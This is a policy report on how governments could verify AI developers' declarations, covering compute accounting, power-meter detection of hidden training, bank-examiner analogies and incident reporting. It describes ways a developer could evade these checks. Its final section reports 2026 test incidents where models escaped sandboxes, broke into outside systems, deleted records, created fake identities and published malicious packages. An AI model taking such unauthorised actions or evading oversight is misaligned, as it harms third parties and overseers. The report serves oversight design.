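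- whether the company has clusters it did not declare.

A developer with a secret model could train it on a declared cluster during hours logged as maintenance, or in a building it had never declared. It would choose the route less likely to expose it, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. The developer could also split the work between the cluster and the building, keeping each part too small to count as a large-scale use, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the amount of computing that matters overall.

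### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", or ways to carry out these checks. A full version of any one layer could in principle cover all four checks, so an inspector with several would have a backup if one failed. Baker and colleagues had rival states in mind, but a domestic agency could use the layers as follows.

| Layer | How it would work | Could a domestic agency use it now? |
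|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Not reliably; current features are probably too easy to break |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Only in part; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Devices measure power use and other physical signals | Yes for basic power readings; counting operations needs more research |
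| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report false or missing declarations | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Yes |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Only through other agencies, within the law |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and a frontier model normally has many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Neither method works well if only a few loyal people know about a secret model, and automation could reduce the number who know. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive was reporting by early 2026 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. A secret cluster would still need people to build it, supply it and keep it running.

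The chip layer would give the most detailed view of what a company computes, but a flaw in a chip's design usually can't be fixed after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would cost $120 billion.

A less demanding form of network monitoring would cover only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector record a fingerprint and the time of all traffic in and out. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched that traffic. The method is still a proposal, and it is not designed to find clusters the inspector does not know about.

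### A worked balance

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the basic formula for a cloud provider to work out how much computing a customer has used:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is a chip's actual computing speed as a share of its theoretical peak. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

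Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The developer declares 2.9 × 10^26, leaving a gap of about 0.2 × 10^26. Nearly 7,000 of the chips would do that much computation in the whole 90 days. The gap is also about twice the training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

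However, the gap does not show that the developer hid anything. If the official's utilisation figure is off by 10% in relative terms, the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 44%, which changes the total by about 0.3 × 10^26 in either direction:

| True utilisation | Operations the chips did | Operations declared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | −0.1 × 10^26 |
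| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 0.2 × 10^26 |
| 44% | 3.4 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 |

At 36% utilization, the developer has declared more work than its chips could have done, perhaps because of a counting error. At 44%, it could have hidden a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations. Even a declaration that matched the estimate exactly would not rule out hidden work. If the developer had declared 3.1 × 10^26 operations and its chips had really achieved 44%, they could have done another 3 × 10^25.

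The error may also be larger than 10%. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software. A developer uses its chips for a changing mixture of training, experiments and answering users, so no single utilisation figure applies to all of that work.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an operation. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is faster than fetching the stored result. A company that leaves out these repeats will report a lower total than one that counts every operation its chips performed, even if both report honestly.

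Repeating the balance every quarter helps if the errors are random. After four such quarters the gaps would add up to about 0.8 × 10^26, while the combined error would be about 0.6 × 10^26, because some of the errors would cancel out. But if the official overestimates utilisation in the same way every time, the error grows fourfold, just as the total gap does, to 1.2 × 10^26, and a year of data is no more informative than a quarter.

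To stop a developer from blaming a gap on low utilisation, the official could assume that the chips ran efficiently. At 50% utilisation, the declared work should have taken about 161 million of the 216 million available chip-hours. An honest developer that achieved only 40% utilisation would then seem unable to account for a quarter of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what companies can achieve in practice, and giving a company technical help to reach that level if necessary.

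### Records that narrow the error

An official can replace some of these assumptions with records, preferably ones held by people outside the developer's control.

| Record | Who holds it | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | The developer; a cloud provider may hold its own allocation logs | Which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long |
| Cloud invoices and usage records | The cloud provider and the developer's finance staff | How much computing the developer rented |
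| Power readings | The data-centre operator and the electricity supplier | Whether chips were busy when the developer says they were idle |
| Chip purchase and shipping records | The developer, chip makers, server builders and resellers | How many chips the developer has |

The scheduler is the software that assigns work to chips, so its logs are usually the best place to begin. Suppose they show that repairs and idle time took up 5% of the 90 days, and that utilisation for the rest was 40%, with a relative error of 2% either way. The chips then did about 2.95 × 10^26 operations, and the gap shrinks to 0.05 × 10^26. At the upper end of the error, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations could still be unaccounted for. That maximum is nearly four-fifths lower than before, but still enough to train a model above the EU's threshold.

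The developer controls these logs, so it could delete a secret job and list the chips as idle. Power readings can help detect this because busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones. A reading for the whole data centre might not reveal 5,000 busy chips among 100,000, but meters on individual server racks could, because the official would know which racks should have been idle.

Cloud providers already collect most of the data needed to account for rented computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they use it for billing and fraud detection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers add up each customer's computing, compare the total with the hours billed, and report it twice a year. A provider has little reason to help a customer hide a model, unless it is also that customer's investor or partner.

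The number of chips is harder to establish than the formula suggests. Nvidia sells some AI chips directly, and others reach buyers through distributors, many small resellers, and server builders such as Dell, so no single seller has the full list. The US Commerce Department holds export filings, but these show how many chips companies have shipped over time, not how many are in a building today. They also don't cover chips that an American developer buys and uses in the United States.

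On-site chip counts can also be wrong. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's description of the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers while the real machines were already in China. Inspectors should therefore check that the machines work and choose for themselves which ones to open.

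### What power readings can show

Converting a data centre's electricity use into a number of operations is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the chip, its cooling and the kind of calculation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computing consistent with a power reading. An inspector can tighten this limit by learning more about the hidden work, such as which number format it used, but a power meter cannot supply that information.

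The pattern of power use can reveal more than the total. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. Using an ordinary meter that took two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in data centres declared to be only running models, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

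Kimpson and colleagues also tested ways a developer could hide its training. The most successful method avoided detection for a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result. All the power data were simulated. Some innocent work, such as large batches of model evaluations, can also produce a rhythm in power use similar to that of training.

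A sensor closer to the chips performed well on real hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing to graphics chips and trained a detector on permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which forbidden training alternated with declared use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 100,000 chips each had a detector with that false alarm rate, the official would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large data centre would need a much lower rate or a way to combine the signals. The detector can also fail without warning if the developer secretly trains a model while the inspector records what permitted work looks like.

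These methods suit a data centre that has promised not to train models at all. A frontier developer is legitimately training models most of the time, so an official would learn nothing new by detecting the pattern of training in its main data centre. The official needs to know how many training runs there were and how large each was.

### What a computing balance can miss

A developer could rent chips abroad and do the work outside its declared data centres. The missing 0.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 15 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, that would cost about $29 million, which a large developer could easily pay. A domestic cloud provider would have to answer an official's questions about the bill, but a foreign one might refuse. The developer could also split the work among several providers so that none of them saw an unusually large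 customer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The official can also check the developer's own payments and ask what each large computing bill was for.

A developer could also declare a training run as ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. The official can compare that claim with the amount of text customers paid for. This comparison is much less helpful when the developer claims the use was internal, because no customer has a record of internal use.

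Ordinary use of one model can also be part of making another. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Producing those answers is normal use of the larger model, and training the smaller one may take so little computing power that it falls within the margin of error. A company could therefore declare every operation truthfully and still leave the new model off its list. To find it, the official would have to ask what the company did with the larger model's answers.

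Other improvements need even less computing. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for internal research. Making such a version from an existing model takes little training, so a balance could not show whether a company has three variants or thirty. Some internal AI systems may also be able to start training runs themselves. The people who write the declaration might then omit a model because they don't know it exists.

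The amount of computing that a developer can hide within the error also becomes more dangerous over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a hidden run of 0.2 × 10^26 operations three years from now would produce the same ability as a run of 1.6 × 10^26 today. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody can police a fixed level of ability indefinitely this way. They see the method as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences.

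### The internal models Axios described

Mills's sources said in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, officials could no longer rely on a public release to reveal that a model was missing from a declaration.

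A balance could help reveal such a model if it came from a very large training run. On the 100,000 chips in the example, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than nine months, even if the chips did nothing else. No plausible error in utilisation could hide a run that large, so the developer would have to lie about what the chips were doing or use a cluster it had not declared. Heavy internal use of the model would also take up chip time that the developer would have to explain.

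But a model can be much stronger without using much more computing power. Mills reports that rapid improvement is driven partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If a company improved its rewards and kept the training run the same size, the balance would look the same. A count of operations also couldn't show whether a model was hard to control, which was the employees' concern.

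A model's work sometimes reveals that the model exists. Mills gives the example of a mathematician at Anthropic who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. An official with Anthropic's list of internal models for that period could ask which entry produced the proof, when employees first used it and how much computing its training took. If the model met the conditions for the list but was not on it, the official would know that the list was incomplete without having to count chips.

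## Examining a company from inside, as bank supervisors do

Chip counts and power readings can suggest that a model is missing from a developer's list, but they can't show what the model does or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitor. The people who know work inside the company. US bank supervisors deal with the same difficulty by going inside the banks. They have a legal right to examine a bank's books, and some examiners work full time at the largest banks. Even so, JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades its examiners had barely looked at, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 while its supervisors were still drafting a warning.

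### How examiners check a bank's figures

Every quarter, each US bank files a call report, a standard report on its assets, debts, income and losses. The form defines every line, so supervisors can compare a bank's report with those of similar banks and with its own earlier reports. A bank whose loans are growing twice as fast as its competitors' stands out even if all its figures are correct.

Examiners then compare the reports with the bank's records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including most of the largest. Its handbook for examiners, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), calls for a full examination, partly on site, every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, this consists of many smaller examinations. One might cover fraud, processing errors and legal compliance in the credit card business. Examiners also review the bank's accounts every quarter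 and update their view of its risks, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end.

In transaction testing, examiners follow individual transactions through the records. If a bank reports that 1% of its business loans are in trouble, an examiner can pull a sample of loan files and judge whether the borrowers are likely to repay. Examiners can also check that an asset exists and that the bank has recorded it properly. They can ask a bank's customers to confirm its records, but they rarely do, and they need a senior official's approval.

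Examiners can't test everything, so they rely partly on the bank's internal auditors, after checking how good those auditors are. In every examination cycle they must read some of the auditors' working papers, and they rate the audit programme from strong to weak. A good rating lets examiners do less testing of their own.

Examiners who work at a bank full time can also ask for the reports its managers use to run it. Suppose managers receive a daily profit figure for each trading desk, but the supervisor gets only a monthly total for the whole division. The total may be correct, but the bank has chosen to leave out the detail, and the examiner can ask why.

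### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a bipartisan report on the losses. The report concluded that the bank had tried to hide them from regulators and the public, and criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

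The subcommittee found that the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion in 2011, then to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The bank did not alert the OCC to this growth. Its routine reports did not list the portfolio separately, and when the OCC asked for information, the bank replied with general assurances and totals that combined the portfolio with other investments.

Some monthly reports on the investment office also stopped arriving, and the examiners failed to notice. The subcommittee found that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had once ordered staff to stop sending the OCC daily profit reports from the investment bank. Those reports would not have revealed the losses in London, because the investment bank was a separate division, but the order showed the examiners that management was reluctant to share such figures.

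The OCC's examiners at JPMorgan, about 65 of them, had enough information to start asking questions. In the first four months of 2012, the investment office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. One of the limits applied to value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. After the office exceeded that limit in January, the bank introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which ended the breach. An examiner who asked for the old and new estimates side by side would easily have seen that the measured risk had fallen because of the new model, while the portfolio was growing.

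The traders had also changed how they valued their positions. One day they recorded a loss of $12 million when the actual loss was $600 million, according to Fortune (2013). The firms on the other side of the trades disputed the bank's valuations by hundreds of millions of dollars. A list of those disputes would have let examiners check the portfolio's value without relying on the traders.

JPMorgan acknowledged mistakes but denied concealing losses or risks. CBS News' *Senate panel faults JPMorgan in "Whale" trade* quotes the bank's statement that senior management "acted in good faith" and never intended to mislead anyone. Ina Drew, who had run the investment office, told senators that the London traders had inflated their valuations without her knowledge. If so, examiners who saw only her reports would have seen the same false figures she did and would have needed to test individual trades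 to find the problem. In September 2013, the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to settle with four regulators and admitted that it had broken US securities law.

### When a report stops arriving

A missing report is evidence of concealment, though often weak evidence. Suppose an AI developer sends a government a weekly count of alerts from the monitor that watches its internal agents, and one week the count doesn't arrive. The reason may be innocent, such as an engineer's holiday or a change of software. If reports go missing in 2% of ordinary weeks but in 20% of weeks when a company has something to hide, a missing report multiplies the odds of concealment by ten. An official who had put the chance of concealment at 2% should now put it at about 17%. That is enough to justify phoning the company the same day, but not accusing it of concealment.

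The official should first ask whether the company still produces the report for its own managers. If it does, someone may have decided to stop sending it. If it doesn't, the company may now know less about its own agents than it did the week before, which is a safety problem even if nobody is hiding anything.

To notice a gap, the recipient needs a calendar that lists every report due and every figure each should contain. Software can then check for missing figures, which helps because a table missing from a report that arrives on time is easier to overlook than a missing report. The calendar should also record changes of method, since JPMorgan's reports still contained a risk estimate after the bank had changed how it calculated the figure.

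### Silicon Valley Bank

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had found many of its weaknesses before it failed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was its main federal supervisor and published a review of its own work in April 2023. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mostly with uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

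At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six of them dated from November 2021 and concerned liquidity, the ability to pay depositors who withdraw their money. But supervisors did not lower the bank's ratings until August 2022, and even then they rated its parent company's liquidity as satisfactory. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

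The Federal Reserve attributed the delay partly to supervisors seeking consensus and gathering more evidence when they already had plenty. The bank's old rating also influenced them. In November 2021, staff wondered whether they could reasonably lower a rating they had called satisfactory only that July. According to the review's summary, supervisory policy in those years had also put more of the burden of proof on supervisors, which made some of them slower to act. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the approach to supervising the bank had not evolved as the bank grew and became more complex.

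In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk. They raised these only in written advisories or spoken observations, which did not oblige the bank to act. They did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, four months before the collapse.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* acknowledges that supervisors missed some key issues. A common measure of stable funding also misled them, because it excluded certain kinds of deposit but counted the bank's large, uninsured accounts as reliable. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it judged every developer by the share of agent sessions its monitor examines, since a developer could score 99% while its most capable agents ran in the unexamined 1%.

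Like JPMorgan, the bank changed how it measured risk when the results were unfavorable. In April 2022 it had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk, so it lowered the measured risk by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. Later that year it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and switched to less conservative assumptions. Management's updates to the board of directors did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022.

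The reviewers acknowledged that they had worked quickly and with hindsight. It was harder in 2021 to tell which of the bank's many problems would be fatal. But supervisors could see without hindsight that serious findings had been open for more than a year. When an AI agency issues a serious finding, it could set a deadline for fixing the problem and have someone outside the examination team decide what to do if the developer misses it.

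### Lighter examination since 2025

US agencies have since moved towards lighter examination. In November 2025, new Federal Reserve principles told supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025) reports that they were to pay less attention to "processes, procedures and documentation" that do not threaten a bank's soundness. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that the change was meant to sharpen supervisors' focus, not narrow it. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were making the same shift, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach to Bank Supervision*. The OCC had already removed reputation risk from its handbook in March 2025.

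The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), updated on 30 April, allows examiners to raise lesser shortcomings as nonbinding observations, which earlier guidance had told them to stop using. It also reminds them that a 1999 law requires them to rely as far as possible on the work of a bank's primary supervisor when they evaluate its parent company. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judges in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that, on balance, the principles favour the banks.

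Supporters of the change can cite Silicon Valley Bank as an example. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors there had been distracted from the bank's core risks, and that examinations had come to resemble management consulting. Many of the bank's 31 open findings were about governance and technology, and none was about interest-rate risk until the bank's last few months. On this view, a shorter list would have made the important problem easier to see.

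Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who had commissioned the review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025). One good argument for his caution is that poor processes often become visible before the losses they cause. Nonbinding observations also worked badly at the bank, where examiners spent years raising interest-rate problems informally because they did not think them serious enough for a formal finding. The new principles would help if examiners reliably recognised which risks were material, but these examiners underestimated the bank's interest-rate risk.

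An AI agency has more reason than a bank supervisor to examine processes. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but an AI company has no comparable record of how close its models have come to causing serious harm. Much of the available evidence is about processes, such as who can start a training run and what happens when a monitor raises an alert. Because the agency could waste months checking whether documents have the right headings, it should start with the processes whose failure could let a dangerous model run unsupervised.

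### An examiner inside an AI company

An examiner of an AI company would need standing access to its internal dashboards and safety documents, so that they could look things up without making a new request each time. The dashboards might show which models are running, how much computing power each uses and how many alerts are unread. An examiner could compare these figures with the company's last declaration in an afternoon. The company could build a tidier dashboard for inspection, so the examiner should occasionally ask an engineer to open the one they normally use and compare the two.

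When a company changes its method, it should report the results of both the old and new methods for three months. If the company raised the threshold at which its monitor sends an alert, and alerts fell by 60%, the examiner would see how much of the fall came from the new threshold.

Transaction testing also has a close equivalent at an AI developer. An official outside the company can ask for the review records of a few changes to its training software, but an examiner inside can follow one change from start to finish and see whether a person or a model proposed it and what the tests showed before it took effect.

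Interviews should include staff well below management. At JPMorgan, on Drew's account, the traders knew about the inflated valuations but their manager did not. At an AI company, the examiner might talk to the person who read the monitor's alerts last night or the engineer who had to restart an agent that broke a rule. The examiner should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present. Interviewing everyone on a few important teams in turn helps, because then being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

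The examiner should also be able to read what the board of directors reads. Suppose the safety team writes in a memo that the monitor misses a third of simulated attacks, but the government receives only the sentence "Monitoring is in place for all internal agents." If the board's papers also contain only that sentence, the figure was probably lost between the safety team and the board, and the directors may be as badly informed as those at Silicon Valley Bank. If the board's papers give the figure, the company's leaders knew it and the declaration left it out. The examiner would raise different concerns with the company in each case. Companies could remove legal advice from the papers before sharing them, as long as they marked each removal.

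### The cost in experts

This kind of examination would use a lot of scarce staff. Placing six examiners at each of five companies would take 30 people. At $300,000 each a year, including secure equipment and travel, they would cost $9 million, nearly all of CAISI's $10 million budget. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, mainly to answer one question about one company.

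Government salaries make the shortage worse, because people who can judge a training pipeline could earn far more working on one. An agency could save staff by examining only the companies with the strongest models. It could also keep two residents at each company and send a shared team of specialists from one company to the next. The residents would notice changes, and the specialists would have the skills to investigate them. An agency that could fund only the residents or the specialists should probably choose the specialists, since residents without technical support would depend on the company to explain what they saw.

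Internal audit could save the examiner more work, provided the company has auditors who do not report to the people building the models. As in banking, the examiner would have to check the auditors' work before relying on it.

### The risk of capture

Examiners who spend years at a company may come to see its problems as the company does. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of large banks and found that examiners were often too deferential. Some of the staff he interviewed said that colleagues had been captured by the banks they supervised.

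The risk is probably greater in AI. Most people with the necessary skills have worked at one of a few companies, have friends there or might be offered a job there, as a member of METR's team was by Anthropic. For a year or two after examiners leave, a government could bar them from working for any company they had examined, although this would make recruitment harder.

The OCC rotates its lead examiners at midsize and large banks. An earlier edition of the OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* explained that this keeps their perspective "objective and fresh". But a new examiner has to learn how the company works, and in the meantime knows much less about it than the company does. At an AI company, where the important models may change within months, a two-year posting with staggered replacements might be a reasonable compromise.

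New examiners can also inherit their predecessors' opinions. In 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory team was replaced and grew from about 8 people to 20. The new team started from the previous team's view that the bank was sound, which made it harder to lower the bank's ratings. A new AI examiner should therefore write an independent first assessment before reading the predecessor's conclusions. Someone at headquarters who has never worked at the company could then ask both examiners to explain any large difference.

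Some closeness is useful, since an engineer may tell a familiar examiner something they would never put in an email. But if an examiner has been at a company for two years and has never reported anything its managers disliked, the examiner's headquarters should find out why.

### What existed by late 2026

METR had come closest to examining an AI company from inside, because its staff had employee-like access at Anthropic. The access depended on Anthropic's agreement and covered only that company.

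The EU AI Office had the strongest legal power. It could demand information, perhaps including particular board papers, but it had not announced any programme to place examiners inside companies. CAISI and UK AISI mostly examined models rather than the companies that made them.

| Part of bank supervision | Closest AI equivalent in early December 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quarterly reports | California's quarterly risk summaries | No standard set of figures to compare across companies |
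| Full-time examiners | METR's team at Anthropic | Voluntary, and at one company |
| Interviews below management | METR's interviews at Anthropic | No legal right to choose whom to interview |
| Legal right to records | The EU's Article 91 | Requests from outside, not standing access |
| Review of internal audit | Illinois's independent audits, from 2028 | Outside auditors, and no audits yet |
| Access to board papers | No announced standing right | A recipient would have to ask for each paper |
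| Rotation of examiners | No announced programme | No government had resident examiners to rotate |

A government could add several of these measures without building a full inspectorate. CAISI could ask for read-only access to one dashboard at each company when it next renegotiates its agreements, and California could publish a standard form for the quarterly summaries it receives from developers. Without a new law, a developer could decline CAISI's request. California's form would also be voluntary unless the law let the state require it, but officials would at least see which lines each company had left blank.

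## Checking incident reports against other sources

Even an examiner stationed inside a company cannot look up an incident that nobody there has noticed. In January 2026, during a security test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into the real systems of outside organisations, and Anthropic did not find out until August. A model uses chips and electricity whenever it runs, but a break-in may leave only a few lines in one of millions of transcripts. The developer holds those transcripts, so it often learns of an incident before any official does and then decides whether it was serious enough to report.

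### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law reserves "catastrophic" for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident);
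- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

These definitions leave out most near misses. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. If a model broke into a bank and lied to the bank's staff, the developer might not have to report that either, because the fourth kind of incident covers only deception of the developer. An earlier version of New York's law was broader. According to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, evidence of an increased risk of critical harm could be enough to require a report.

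California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York will give it 72 hours, and that period also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). California's duty applies only once an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so a developer there could investigate a suspicion for a month before its 15 days began. Both states cut the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

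The two states require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An official should also ask how the developer found the incident and where else it looked. Developers may correct a report later, but neither law requires them to.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates. The company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It told the victims on 27 July and published its account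 on 30 July.

All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access.

If New York's law had been in force and had covered these incidents, Anthropic would have had to report them by about 27 July. California's deadline would have been 8 August. In its account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the three organisations, but does not mention notifying any government.

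The first search missed some transcripts, including those that recorded the January break-in. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR, so preparing for the review revealed an incident before METR had started work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

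The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. The September assessment says that Opus 4.7 deleted records at one victim, which the July account does not mention. In July Anthropic had credited an internal research model with stopping once it realised that its target was real. When the company reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued the attack. An official who closed the case in July would have underestimated the damage and misunderstood the cause, so the recipient should set a date for a second report when it receives the first.

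Meta's incident became public in early August. Meta confirmed it on 5 August, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Osmonbekov (2026) credits The Information with the first report and quotes Meta's promise of a "full retrospective" in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

Google took longer to confirm its incident. In May, its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all "relevant labs" in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

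Google had not disclosed the break-ins because, according to its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, "the model acted appropriately". Gemini had reportedly stopped each time without taking any information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). But it had already guessed one password and used login details from public software repositories to enter the other two systems. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but Anthropic disclosed that case. If an official had asked both companies for their "misalignment incidents", the two lists would not have been comparable, even if both companies answered honestly. It would be better to ask for every case in which a model entered a system outside its test.

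According to the *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's own security team noticed data leaving a test on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access but had no monitor watching the test as it ran. It published its findings on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

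| Incident | Who found it | From discovery to the public | When a government is known to have learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 6 days | 30 July, from the public account |
| Anthropic's fourth, January | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | Between 9 days and about 6 weeks | 9 September, from the public account |
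| Meta's | Not public; Irregular says it notified labs in late July | Probably one to two weeks | Early August, from press reports |
| Google's three, May | Not public; Irregular says it notified labs in late July | About 7 weeks after Irregular's notice | 18 September, from Google's confirmation |
| UK AISI's, 25–28 July | UK AISI's security team | 7 days | 28 July, when UK AISI found it |

The companies may have told officials earlier in private. California's law was in force throughout, but it probably did not require a report of any of these incidents. No account mentions an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, and Mythos 5 used the fake identities it created during the UK test against a software project's volunteers, not against Anthropic. New York's definition would probably not cover these incidents either.

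The code of practice for the EU's AI Act is broader. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to file a first report, though the Act may not cover such tests.

### Who else might know

Victims may not be able to confirm an incident report. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Companies that host software may have better records. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. PyPI therefore had a record of the attack months before Anthropic looked for one, but probably could not tell that an AI model was responsible. An official would need the internet addresses and account names from the developer's tests to use such records.

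In the British case, a maintainer refused to accept the malicious code, and a member of the public opened it in a secure environment because it looked suspicious. Both states' laws let members of the public report incidents, so people like these could contact a state directly.

Irregular would have been the best source, because it was involved in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. An official who read Anthropic's account on 30 July could have asked Irregular that day which other developers had used the same set-up. Irregular's contracts might have prevented it from answering, so a recipient should ask each developer in advance to let its suppliers report incidents to the government.

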